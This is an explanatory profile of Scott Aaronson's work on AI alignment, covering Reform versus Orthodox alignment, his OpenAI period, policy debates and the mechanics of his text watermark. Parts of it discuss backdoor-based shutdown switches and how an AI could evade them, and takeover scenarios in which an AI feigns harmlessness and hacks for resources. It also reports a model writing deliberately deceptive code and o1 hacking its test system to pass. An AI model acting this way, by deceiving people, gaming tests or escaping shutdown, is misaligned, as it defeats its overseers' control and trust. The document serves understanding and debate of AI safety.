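# Scott Aaronson on AI alignment: "Reform" alignment, watermarking, and why he was not terrified

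## Aaronson's career and his earlier views on machine intelligence

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, where he holds a chair in computer science and directs the Quantum Information Center. Most of his research concerns what quantum computers can and cannot do. He has written the blog Shtetl-Optimized since 2005. From 2022 to 2024, he took leave from the university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

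His subject there was AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. He focused mostly on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Aaronson is known in this field for contrasting "Orthodox" and "Reform" alignment, for a way of hiding a detectable statistical signal in a model's text, and for a 2023 essay on why AI did not terrify him. This work came late in his career. In 2008 his best guess was that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away, and he has since written frankly about how he got that wrong.

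### Complexity theory, and an early exit from AI

Complexity theorists study how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Aaronson explains the field through its classes of problems in The Texas Orator's *An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson*. P contains the yes-or-no questions that an ordinary computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as whether a number is prime or whether a road map connects every city. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as sudoku. The field's most famous question is whether P and NP are the same class.

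Aaronson specialises in BQP, the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently. In his blog's tagline, he warns readers that such a machine does not simply try every answer at once. It can hold all the answers in superposition, but a measurement returns one of them at random, so a useful algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel each other out.

Aaronson worked on AI before he turned to quantum computing. He told the physicist Stephen Hsu that at Cornell he worked with the AI researcher Bart Selman and wrote code for the university's robot soccer team. His teammates would propose a scheme for the goalkeeper, and he would spend weeks proving that it posed an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP), by which time they had moved on to another scheme. He went to Berkeley in 2000 as a machine learning student and moved to Umesh Vazirani's quantum computing group after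 a year. He told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he switched because, although machine learning clearly mattered, he could not make clean mathematical statements that answered the questions he cared about. He later taught at MIT for nine years before moving to Austin.

### "The Singularity Is Far"

The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted that by about 2045 advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people leave biology behind and upload their minds to computers. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post, Aaronson granted that the laws of physics allow this but rejected the date. His first reason was that complexity theorists, faced with a question as hard as how to build a human-level AI, learn to look for an easier question that must be answered first, and to distrust any estimate of how long the hard one will take. He added that distant goals often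 turn out to be the wrong goals, that other people were already covering the subject well, and that the Doomsday Argument (the probabilistic argument that humanity is unlikely to be near the start of a very long history) should temper optimism about the far future. His own time in AI had also given him the impression that the field was lively but had a very long way to go. Pressed for a number, he guessed "many more centuries or millennia", with room for surprises.

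Aaronson also doubted in the post that future AIs would be as far beyond human understanding as humans are beyond a dog's. He pointed out that every computer past a certain threshold can simulate every other, only more slowly, so a mind ten thousand times faster than ours would make history hard to follow but not incomprehensible. This is a strange argument from a complexity theorist, whose field exists because the gap between what is possible in principle and what is possible in a reasonable time matters so much.

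Two people who had thought about the subject longer than Aaronson replied to his post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the view that superhuman AI will probably destroy humanity, objected in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that AI was far away. Yudkowsky noted that powered flight still looked fifty years off when it was five years off. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Aaronson on Singularity*, agreed with much of the post but thought it missed the point, which was to avoid being blindsided. Hanson expected AI within about half a century by a different route, emulating whole human brains.

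Aaronson had read Hanson and Yudkowsky since 2006 or 2007, when both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, and many of his own readers also read LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's followers gathered. (Their circle overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good.) He told Filan that he had neither endorsed nor dismissed their worries, but the lack of a research programme put him off. He thought scientists need an external way to find out when they are wrong, either a clear mathematical theory or data, and for years the study of AI risk had neither.

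In a recorded dialogue with Yudkowsky in 2009, he went further, saying that for all he knew superhuman AI was thousands of years away. Critics dug up the recording in 2023, and in *On being wrong about AI* Aaronson conceded that he should have taken seriously the prospect that AI would change civilisation within a decade or so. In his defence, he argued that hardly anyone had foreseen what would come from simply making neural networks larger, and that Yudkowsky had instead expected somebody to make a revolutionary discovery. Aaronson himself had wondered in 2014 why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, but had assumed that the experts had a good reason.

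The mitigation is partly fair. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2008 comment that "Moore's Law isn't going to work for doodlysquat on AI", and cheap computing power turned out to drive much of the progress. But the error that Aaronson went on to identify in his own thinking is very close to the one Yudkowsky had pointed out in the same comment. Aaronson had thought of "it might take thousands of years" as an expression of radical uncertainty, but in practice it put the whole burden of proof on people who predicted dramatic change and none on people who predicted continuity. He concluded that not knowing the future doesn't justify planning as if everything will stay roughly the same.

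### Can a machine have a mind?

That retraction concerned what machines can do. Whether they also think or feel is a separate question, and Aaronson complained in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he published in February 2024, that people constantly confuse the two. He coined the word "Justaism" for the habit of saying that a language model is "just a" next-token predictor or "just a" stochastic parrot, and then concluding that it cannot matter much. When one reader insisted that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, Aaronson replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation. A commenter on the talk pointed out that this did not address a stronger objection, that the models have no internal picture of the world. Aaronson accepted that deeper questions remained, but said that the cruder view dominated large parts of linguistics and cognitive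 science and needed an answer first.

He has also spent years arguing with people who claim to know where minds come from. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that human understanding cannot be computation. He bases this on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Penrose argues that a computer working inside such a system cannot establish that the system is consistent, while a human can see that it is from outside. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply he delivered to Penrose in person in 2016, Aaronson answered that he, at least, cannot see this. He would bet heavily on the consistency of ordinary arithmetic and somewhat less confidently on that of standard set theory, and he has no idea about some exotic extensions of set theory. He reaches these judgments by fallible guesswork,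 and nothing in Gödel's theorem stops a program from using the same guesswork. Alan Turing had made much the same reply in 1950. Aaronson added that even if brains could solve uncomputable problems, this would be a big hardware upgrade and would leave consciousness as mysterious as before.

His objection to Integrated Information Theory is more technical. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed that a system is conscious to the degree that it has a large value of Φ, a measure of how far its parts depend on one another. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, defines it roughly as follows. Take n variables and a rule that updates them all at once, and split the variables into two groups, A and B. Fix B's inputs, set A's at random, and measure the entropy of B's outputs, meaning the number of bits by which they vary. Call the result EI(A→B),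 the influence of A on B. Then do the same in the other direction and add:

Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The system's Φ is the value of this sum at the split where the sum is smallest relative to the size of the smaller group.

Aaronson then built a system that has an enormous Φ and does almost nothing. Each of its n variables holds a number modulo a large prime p, and the update rule multiplies the list of variables by a fixed matrix. He chose a Vandermonde matrix, in which row i lists the successive powers of i. Every block of this matrix passes on as much information as a block of its size can. With a small adjustment to break ties between splits, Φ is (n/2) log₂ p, half of all the information in the system. If n is about 10¹⁴, Φ exceeds any plausible figure for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates a polynomial at a list of points, the sort of arithmetic a DVD player uses to correct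 errors.

In a response that Aaronson published in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted the theory's implication that simple networks of this kind would be conscious. The calculation therefore refutes the theory only for someone who thinks, as Aaronson does, that agreement with common sense about clear cases is essentially the only test of a theory of consciousness. That view seems right, since nobody can measure consciousness directly, but Tononi rejected it.

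Anyone can copy a program, rewind it and run it again, but nobody knows how to do that to a person. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asked whether the obstacle is physics or only present technology. If neurons and synapses form a clean digital layer with only noise beneath it, then a good enough scanner could copy a mind. If the details that make someone that particular person go down to the quantum level, the no-cloning theorem applies, which rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. People would then be unpredictable in a stronger sense than dice are, since an observer could not even assign reliable probabilities to their choices. He called this "Knightian freedom" but said he remained sceptical of the picture himself.

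Aaronson applied the idea in his 2024 talk, suggesting that an AI's poem seems to have little value because one can press refresh and get a thousand more, whereas a human being commits to one version and dies. He suggested that developers might train AIs to protect and defer to minds that nobody can copy, but admitted that uncopyability would be no defence against an AI that did not care about it. A commenter objected that bacteria would qualify too. Aaronson answered that value attaches to intelligence and uncopyability mixed so closely that one cannot remove the uncopyability and keep the intelligence. This answer excludes bacteria but does not explain why being hard to copy should matter morally.

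By September 2026, Aaronson was ready to reject theories that place self-reference at the heart of intelligence. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had taught a generation of readers, himself included, to expect it there, and that Penrose, on the opposite side of the debate, had agreed it was important. But AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, he argued, and no engineer had to build self-reference into them. They can talk about themselves because they can talk about everything else in their training text. He claimed no such progress on consciousness, which he wrote remains "extremely mysterious", and said that for all anyone knows, Hofstadter or even Penrose could still be right about it.

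### Testing GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, Aaronson and Ernest Davis tested GPT-4, the best language model of the day, on science and mathematics. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was more sceptical of AI than Aaronson. For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023), they wrote 105 original problems at high school and college level before trying the systems. They gave the problems to GPT-4 with either Wolfram Alpha, a mathematical answer engine, or Code Interpreter, which let the model write and run Python programs. Davis wrote 32 "arbitrary" numerical problems and 53 that needed no calculation. Aaronson wrote 20 numerical problems meant to be interesting in their own right.

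In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) put the same questions to a newer OpenAI model that September, soon after its release. The table counts only fully correct answers.

| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical (32) | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-free (53) | 28 | 31 | 48 |
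| Motivated numerical (20) | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| All (105) | 47 | 53 | 90 |

The middle row makes GPT-4 look better than it was, since 36 of those 53 questions had only two possible answers and guessing would get about 18 of them right. Davis and Aaronson rated its overall level as that of "a middling undergraduate student", but with an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. With either aid, GPT-4 could find the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible in binary arithmetic, yet it denied that two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan could live 100 miles apart. It did best on problems that a single formula could solve and badly on those that a person would solve by picturing the situation. It also often failed to phrase a question in a form that Wolfram Alpha could use.

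The two researchers warned that their problem sets were too small and haphazard for statistical conclusions. The answers had also been online since September 2023, so o1-preview might have been trained on them, though Davis doubted that this had much effect. Even so, a rise from about half to 90 out of 105 in little more than a year is hard to attribute to noise. Davis compared the newer model to a strong mathematics or physics major with a calculator and access to Wikipedia, and found that most of its remaining errors involved spatial reasoning.

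### OpenAI

Aaronson was already a year into his leave at OpenAI when he ran those tests. The job grew out of a comment thread on his blog, where readers asked what it would take to get him working on alignment. As he recounted in *OpenAI!* in June 2022, he treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and said that he would need a technical problem he could hope to answer, "even just a small one". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety group, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. Aaronson protested that he was a quantum theorist with a family, students and a laboratory in Texas. OpenAI let him work from Austin, visit San Francisco occasionally and keep 30 per cent of his time for his quantum centre.

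His job was to find out what complexity theory could contribute to making AI do what people want. He told Filan that the company's hopes rested heavily on an analogy with IP = PSPACE, a 1990 theorem. It shows that a questioner with very little computing power can learn the truth from an all-powerful but untrustworthy respondent by choosing the right sequence of questions. For example, a superintelligent alien could convince us in a short conversation that White has a forced win at chess, and we would not have to trust the alien, because a false claim would almost certainly fail one of our checks. Replacing the questioner with a human and the alien with an AI gives the outline of a method for supervising machines cleverer than their supervisors. Paul Christiano, whom Aaronson had taught at MIT and who had helped found OpenAI's safety group, did much to bring this idea into the field.

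Aaronson never got the idea beyond an analogy. The proof translates a precise mathematical statement, such as "White wins", into polynomials, but nobody has a precise statement of what it would mean for an AI to care about people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him for one in their weekly calls. Aaronson also considered other projects, including a theory of how to learn safely when a single wrong move is fatal and an account of what it means to explain a neural network's output. Work on the insides of neural networks depended too much on trial and error to suit his skills. He made the most progress on cryptographic tools to put in or around a model, especially the watermark.

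Aaronson's one-year leave became two years. By the time he wrote *Openness on OpenAI* in May 2024, Leike and Sutskever had resigned and OpenAI was breaking up the Superalignment team, which they had led and he had belonged to. He wrote that his time there was due to end that summer anyway. He planned to spend the remaining months pushing for the watermark's release, and then to recruit students in Austin to work on problems on the border between complexity theory and AI safety. He wrote that he had mostly avoided the subject for 15 years, and that this now looked like "a huge mistake".

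## What "Reform AI alignment" means and how it was criticised

In November 2022, nearly halfway through his first year at OpenAI, Aaronson responded in a blog post, *Reform AI Alignment*, to the common jibe that AI alignment is a religion with prophets, scriptures and an apocalypse. He replied that, if so, it had grown large enough to split, as Judaism did, and he divided the people who worry about AI into two branches. The "Orthodox" branch followed Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "Reform" branch, in which Aaronson counted himself, included a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences between them.

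| Subject | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | An AI with strange goals that deceives people while it works to destroy them | At least as much, bad people who use AI as a weapon, and much earlier |
| Speed | An AI goes from apparently harmless to murderous within hours or days ("FOOM") | A "slow-moving trainwreck" that informed people see coming for decades but cannot agree to stop |
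| Power of intelligence | A superintelligence could talk its way to any physical resources it needs | Even a hostile AI would need electricity, machinery and probably human allies |
| Existing systems | Of limited interest, because their dangers are trivial beside those to come | One of the only ways to learn which safety ideas work |
| Mainstream science | Too slow, so safety researchers must repudiate its norms | Safety researchers must win it over |
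| The public | Most people cannot understand the problem, so outreach has limited value | Winning broad public support is close to a moral duty |
| "Pivotal acts" | Somebody may have to use an aligned AI to stop anyone from building a dangerous one | Such an act might cause the very catastrophe it was meant to prevent |
| Other world events | They matter only as far as they affect a few elite engineers | War, climate and politics all help to decide who builds AI, and how |

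Boaz Barak (another theoretical computer scientist) and Ben Edelman happened to publish a long essay with a similar outlook at almost the same time. Aaronson noted a "striking amount of convergence" and said that they went into much more detail than he had about which kinds of optimisation are relatively safe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also worked at OpenAI, wrote the fullest reply. He thought Aaronson had described the Orthodox view more or less correctly on the source of danger, existing systems, the public and world events, and he defended that view on all four. He called Aaronson's descriptions of the Orthodox position on speed, pivotal acts, mainstream science and the power of intelligence unfair mischaracterisations. Aaronson considered these corrections quibbles that did not change the main disagreements.

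### Which dangers come first

Both men expected misuse to become dangerous before AI could act alone, but they disagreed about by how long. Aaronson guessed that an AI able to destroy the world with the help of bad people would arrive decades before one that needed no help. Kokotajlo put the gap at about a year, with perhaps a 5 per cent chance that people would destroy the world during it, and thought the risk from a misaligned AI much higher. The difference matters because governments would have time to practise during decades of misuse, but almost none in a single year.

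Aaronson's guess rested on his view that AI would depend on limited connections to the physical world for at least a century. He thought an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to use pandemics, nuclear weapons and other channels that people already know about. Kokotajlo answered that an AI does need electricity and machinery, but the Orthodox claim is that a clever one could get them fairly easily by playing dumb, seeming friendly, and then persuading or hacking its way to more. This did not persuade Aaronson, who wrote that for 15 years he had read Yudkowsky's stories in which an AI emails instructions to a laboratory, which unwittingly makes self-reproducing nanobots, "the end". He expected enormous bottlenecks at that last step.

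He had also joked that intelligence has its limits in the real world, as it does in high school. Several readers objected that charm, leadership and cunning come from the brain too. Aaronson asked why, in that case, winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, don't rule the world. If "intelligence" includes whatever makes people rich and powerful, he would rather talk directly about the ability to gain wealth and power. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, replied that in debates about AI risk the word had always meant something like this, namely the ability to achieve one's goals in an uncertain world. Under her definition the high school analogy fails, because a machine that is intelligent in this sense is nothing like a gifted teenager whom nobody listens to, but the bottlenecks still apply.

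Kosoy also argued that slow progress would not make AI safe. People would put AI in charge of one thing after another because it worked better and cost less, patching over each accident as they went. Eventually they would face "an AI civilization" that already ran the machinery they needed to survive, so it would not need to seize a power station. One can therefore expect Aaronson's slow trainwreck and still think that a misaligned AI is the main danger.

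Kokotajlo pointed out that even Yudkowsky often spoke of a takeoff lasting six months, and said he himself expected one lasting between a few months and a few years. Aaronson suggested calling a year or less "FOOM", a decade or more "not-FOOM", and anything in between indeterminate. He placed himself firmly in the "not-FOOM" camp. One reader thought this was the only disagreement that mattered. If the first superhuman AI would kill everyone unless its makers had aligned it perfectly, the reader argued, nobody could learn by trial and error, but without that assumption AI was one hard-to-predict technology among many.

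### Data or theory

Trial and error is also central to Aaronson's view of research. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk to a student club in Austin that November, he explained that scientists need data or a mathematical theory to find out when they are wrong, a rule that had long kept him away from AI risk. Without either, he warned, a field risks "cult-like dynamics", in which its leaders decide what is important. Quantum computing managed for decades without useful machines because its theory was exact. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has very little theory but vast amounts of data. He told Filan that string theorists, who have neither experiments nor a complete definition of their theory, get by because they can break off small pieces and define those. Alignment researchers were in a similar position until they had systems like GPT-3 to test.

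Reform alignment thus relies on existing systems for data and on mainstream scientists outside the movement to judge its work. Aaronson compared science to a blockchain, a single shared record, and thought that groups which break away to start their own chain usually end badly. Kokotajlo replied that the Orthodox would love mainstream science to join them but doubted that it would move fast enough. He accepted the description "repudiating its norms" if it meant sending results straight to the AI companies instead of waiting for journals. This disagreement is about strategy, though the original wording made it sound like one about standards of evidence. Kosoy thought the entry on existing systems was unfair too, since Yudkowsky had praised some experimental work and MIRI had its own project on training language models.

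Kokotajlo also asked how studying the failures of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could teach anyone to control an AI that might be deceiving its makers. Aaronson replied that recent years had taught him that art and intellectual work were easier to automate than robust physical work, that a little extra training with rewards could suppress a surprising amount of misbehaviour, and that researchers could look inside a model trained to lie and find something like its true beliefs. The last two lessons are relevant to safety, but neither involved a model with any reason of its own to deceive.

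A harder objection is that an experiment on a superhuman agent cannot be repeated if the agent overpowers humans, and results from weaker systems may not carry over. These critics want a mathematical theory of such agents before anyone builds one. Kosoy similarly argued that a proof is also a form of feedback, and that studying aeroplane safety is no substitute for studying aerodynamics. Aaronson's principle allows for theory, so the complaint is that he and his allies relied on data because data were easier to get.

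Aaronson answered that deceit would develop gradually, like every other ability. He told Filan that GPT had been asked for a sorting program that treated the number five differently in a way that nobody inspecting the code would notice. It wrote a condition called "not five" that applied when the number was five. Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's lying and expected to see lying at an elementary school pupil's level next. He agreed that humanity would be doomed if an AI instead went straight from harmlessness to perfect deceit.

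In the lecture, Aaronson argued that researchers should assume AI progress will be gradual, because they could do nothing useful if it were not. He complained that Yudkowsky met every safety proposal with the same "fully general counterargument", that the AI will be smarter than that. Assuming gradual progress is a sound way to choose a research problem, but it is not evidence that progress will be gradual, and a company cannot use it to decide how fast to build. For that, Aaronson needs his separate claim that gradual progress is also more likely. He supported this claim mainly by observing that GPT was learning mathematics much as students do, mistakes included.

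### From the principle to a research agenda

Olle Häggström (2022), a Swedish mathematician who has often lectured on AI risk, wrote that he had "never ever come even close" to the level of Aaronson's talk. The talk surveyed eight approaches: off switches, simulated worlds for testing an AI, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), debates between AIs, weaker AIs that check stronger ones, interactive proofs, a precise statement of human values, and training an AI to learn those values from humanity's stories. For his own work, Aaronson wanted projects that OpenAI could use on current models, that addressed a real worry, and that theoretical computer science could contribute to. He had feared that nothing would meet all three conditions.

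The watermark met them best, since theorists can prove how much text a detector needs to see. Interpretability was harder for a theorist. Aaronson admired an experiment in which Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt prompted a model with false answers until it kept giving them. They found that its inner layers represented the true answer, but later layers overrode it. No theorem explains why this should work, and the model may only represent what its training text treats as true. Theorists might one day define "explanation" as exactly as logicians have defined "proof", which was roughly the aim of Christiano's new organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Aaronson told Filan that he would love to see this done but was less sure than Christiano that it would help with alignment.

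Aaronson proposed using cryptography to build a new kind of off switch for AI. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had shown how to plant a backdoor in a shallow neural network, so that a secret input makes it produce a bizarre output. Even someone who can read every number in the network would have to solve the "planted clique" problem to detect the backdoor. This problem, which computer scientists believe is very hard, is to find a large set of points, all linked to one another, that someone has hidden in an otherwise random web of links. Others saw the result as bad news for interpretability, but Aaronson proposed using such a backdoor as a shutdown command that an AI could not find and remove.

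He and Filan also discussed how an AI might get round the backdoor. It could train a replacement without one, although it would then have to align the replacement. More simply, it could add a rule that it must never output the shutdown command. The hidden behaviour would therefore have to be something the AI might do anyway in its normal work. Nobody knew at the time whether the method extended to deep networks.

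He also tried to work out a theory of learning when a wrong guess is fatal, using the computer game Minesweeper as his model. In a comment under the lecture, he explained that AI developers face a similar choice. A model that is too large may be dangerous, but they learn nothing about danger from one that is too small. He thought they should obviously scale up gradually, but he had no principled way to say how gradually. By spring 2023, the UT Austin Machine Learning Laboratory was advertising "a theory of AI acceleration risk" among his proposals in *2023 Machine Learning Laboratory Public Lecture with Scott Aaronson* (2023).

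Aaronson had tried to formalise morality long before Sutskever asked him for a definition of goodness. His 2014 blog post "Eigenmorality" started from the idea that moral people cooperate with other moral people and refuse to cooperate with immoral ones. The definition is circular, but linear algebra can resolve the circularity, much as it did in Google's original ranking method, which treated web pages as important if important pages linked to them. However, a majority who cooperated with one another in persecuting a minority could get a high score, so an AI that maximised this score would not be one that loved humanity.

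### What would change his mind

Filan asked Aaronson what would move him towards Yudkowsky's camp. Aaronson said the whole discussion would change the first time an AI deceived people for some purpose of its own, for instance by copying itself across the internet and covering its tracks.

He also wanted a test on which cleverer systems would score higher, which people could still mark when the answers were better than any human's, and on which a high enough score would indicate danger. Tests of hacking or deception might work. Famous problems that were unsolved at the time, such as the Riemann hypothesis, might also work, because people can check a proof that they could not have found. This asymmetry defines the class NP in complexity theory, Aaronson's field. The difficulty is connecting the score to danger, since computers had been superhuman at chess for 25 years without alarming anyone.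 But if scores were rising steadily towards a level that people had marked in advance as dangerous, Aaronson would have an argument for abruptly halting AI development that he could explain to any government.

Aaronson would worry less if AI systems became more powerful but clearly remained tools, with no more intention of taking over than Microsoft Excel has. He recognised that this would not reassure Yudkowsky, who could say the systems were biding their time, but Aaronson wanted evidence of that before he worried about it.

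### Politics, and the trouble with labels

The Orthodox community's secrecy had put Aaronson off almost as much as its lack of data. He told Filan that secrecy lets wrong assumptions persist, and that the public would not accept a small club of rational people making decisions for everyone. Replying to Aaronson's post, Kokotajlo compared AI to vaccines, which most people support without understanding them because they trust experts, and argued that the experts therefore had to be convinced first. He asked whether Aaronson would stick to public persuasion if it looked likely to doom the world. Aaronson conceded that he would not, but said that before acting behind the public's back he would remind himself about 500 times that he was "running on corrupted hardware", Yudkowsky's phrase. The warning was topical because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major funder of effective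 altruism, had collapsed that month.

Kokotajlo said that the Orthodox also worry that a pivotal act might backfire, but they expect somebody to build a lethal AI if nobody prevents it. He gave the milder example of using a limited AI to upload the minds of alignment researchers so that they could think faster. But he wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" because people used it to excuse building more powerful AI. Aaronson thought the idea did not help because so little was known about what a useful pivotal act would be.

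Kokotajlo told Aaronson to "crunch the numbers" on other world events. He argued that war and climate change are large risks but small compared with unaligned AI, and that a good future depends on about a thousand engineers doing their jobs well. Aaronson replied that this assumed the conclusion. He told another reader that he knew of no case of anyone forecasting the whole future of civilisation from a single technological advance.

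Some critics rejected the labels. One commenter found the framing aggressive and said that the list did not match the real camps, since many people who fear misaligned superintelligence do not expect doom, and many who are hopeful distrust public campaigns. Others thought that the names turned a question of fact into one of loyalty, and that "Reform" flattered its own side. Another reader scored himself on the eight points and came out Reform on five, Orthodox on two and neither on one. His mixed score supports the complaint about the camps, because a person's view on one point does not settle the rest. Aaronson described "the curse of the moderate", which was having to persuade followers of the psychologist Steven Pinker that superhuman AI was possible, and followers of Yudkowsky that it would not automatically go "FOOM".

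### From "hold our fire" to regulation

His early policy views followed from his faith in feedback. In *Should GPT exist?*, a post from February 2023, Aaronson answered people who wanted language models shut down or withdrawn from public use. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had just told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Aaronson pointed out that 100 million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He argued that if researchers called every rude or mistaken answer a "dangerous alignment failure", the public would have stopped listening by the time a serious one came. He recalled the campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s who made nuclear power so expensive that, in his view, the world burned more fossil fuel instead. He concluded that "until we learn more, we should hold our fire."

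The fact that AI has killed no one so far is weak evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Aaronson made this argument himself the following year, when he told a sceptic that anyone in 1939 who looked only for proven harms from nuclear energy would have found just a few cases of radiation poisoning.

In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in scaling up AI. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked the signatories four questions. Would their reasoning have stopped the printing press? Why six months? How would anyone know when it was safe to resume? And how could people who had ridiculed GPT as a stochastic parrot now call it a threat to human existence? He acknowledged that Yudkowsky, who wanted a complete shutdown, backed by military strikes if necessary, had a consistent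 answer to each.

The last question shows that some signatories were inconsistent, but that is not an argument against a pause. A commenter who had never ridiculed GPT answered the other questions by proposing an 18-month pause, which would give governments time to write rules for the harms they could foresee. Work would resume once the rules were in place. Aaronson did not rule out joining the cause and said that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative model might be enough to persuade him. That spring, in *Quips are what I've got*, he admitted that he had no belief system for deciding a question as large as whether to pause AI.

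By 2024 he had left OpenAI and was supporting a California bill that the company opposed. As he summarised it in *In Support of SB 1047*, the bill required anyone who spent over $100 million on training a model to notify the government and submit a safety plan. It also protected whistleblowers and made clear that a company could be sued if it failed to take reasonable precautions and its AI then caused a catastrophe. Aaronson argued that such a law would matter most if the dangers crept up gradually, and that it would be a piece of tissue paper in front of a tank if AI took off suddenly. In 2023 his belief in gradual change had led him to favour waiting, but he now saw it as a reason to legislate.

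Two commenters, Nick Moran and Aaron Roth, objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for changes that other people made to their models and that nobody could test in advance. Moran thought this would effectively ban companies from publishing a large model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Aaronson accepted that result in the worst cases. He thought the law should deter a company from publishing the weights if it knew that its model could help start a pandemic and that someone could remove the safeguards with a day's computing.

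Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In *Sad times for AI safety*, Aaronson wrote that society could not leave AI to the free market, just as it could not have left thermonuclear weapons to it. He also discussed the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman had returned within days, and OpenAI was now planning to free itself from its non-profit parent's control. Aaronson observed that to many people the old board looked "100% vindicated", and he thought it a shame that the board had not explained its fears clearly at the time. In his 2022 lecture, he had given the non-profit's power to hit the brakes as one reason he preferred OpenAI to its rivals.

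In the comments he said that a "fire alarm" had already sounded when OpenAI's o1 model formed and carried out its own plan to pass a test by hacking the system running it. Almost everyone, he wrote, had once agreed that this would be a moment for alarm, but it had passed "with little fanfare". The warning had not transformed the debate, as he had told Filan a clear enough one would.

The o1 episode fits his forecast that AI would misbehave visibly before it became capable of catastrophe. It is weaker evidence against the Orthodox fear of hidden deception, because people can count only the cases they have noticed.

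## The watermark for language-model text: how it works and who adopted it

Aaronson worked out his watermark in the autumn of 2022. It is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of tokens that someone with a secret key can detect later. In his Austin lecture that November, he said it might catch students who handed in chatbot-written essays, propagandists who flooded blogs with machine-written comments, and people who imitated someone's style to incriminate that person. The scheme changes how the software picks each token from the model's list of candidates, without changing the model.

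### Picking a token

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" but hardly "sugary", and the software uses a random number to choose between the likely words.

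Aaronson replaced that random number with the output of a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Call the probability of token i pᵢ. The function takes the key, the last few tokens of the text and token i, and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the function returns 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey". The software computes 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 for "overcast" and 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.57 for "grey", so it writes "grey". It would have chosen a word with a probability of one in a thousand only if the function had returned more than about 0.9994 for that word.

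This rule leaves the model's probabilities intact, and the proof is short. The token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is also the one with the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ, as taking logarithms and reversing the sign shows. If rᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ exceeds a given value t exactly when rᵢ is below e^(−pᵢt), and the probability of that is e^(−pᵢt). Waiting times for random events follow the same law, called the exponential distribution. One can therefore picture each token as an alarm that goes off at a random moment, at an average rate of pᵢ, with the first alarm winning. The other tokens' rates add up to 1 − pᵢ, so the chance that they are all still silent at time t is e^(−(1−pᵢ)t). The probability that token i goes off first is

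∫₀^∞ pᵢ e^(−pᵢt) · e^(−(1−pᵢ)t) dt = ∫₀^∞ pᵢ e^(−t) dt = pᵢ

Researchers call such a watermark "distortion-free", meaning that each token's probability, averaged over keys, stays the same. Aaronson's scheme is equivalent to a sampling method that statisticians already knew as the Gumbel-max trick, and most later papers use that name for it.

### Detecting the mark

A reader of Aaronson's blog asked how anyone could detect the watermark without the prompt, since a word that is likely after one prompt may be unlikely after another. In a reply under his August 2026 post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson called this more or less the main technical problem his scheme had solved. Each r depends only on the key, the token and the few tokens before it, and the detector has all of these. It recalculates r for every token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r), which is large when r is close to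 1.

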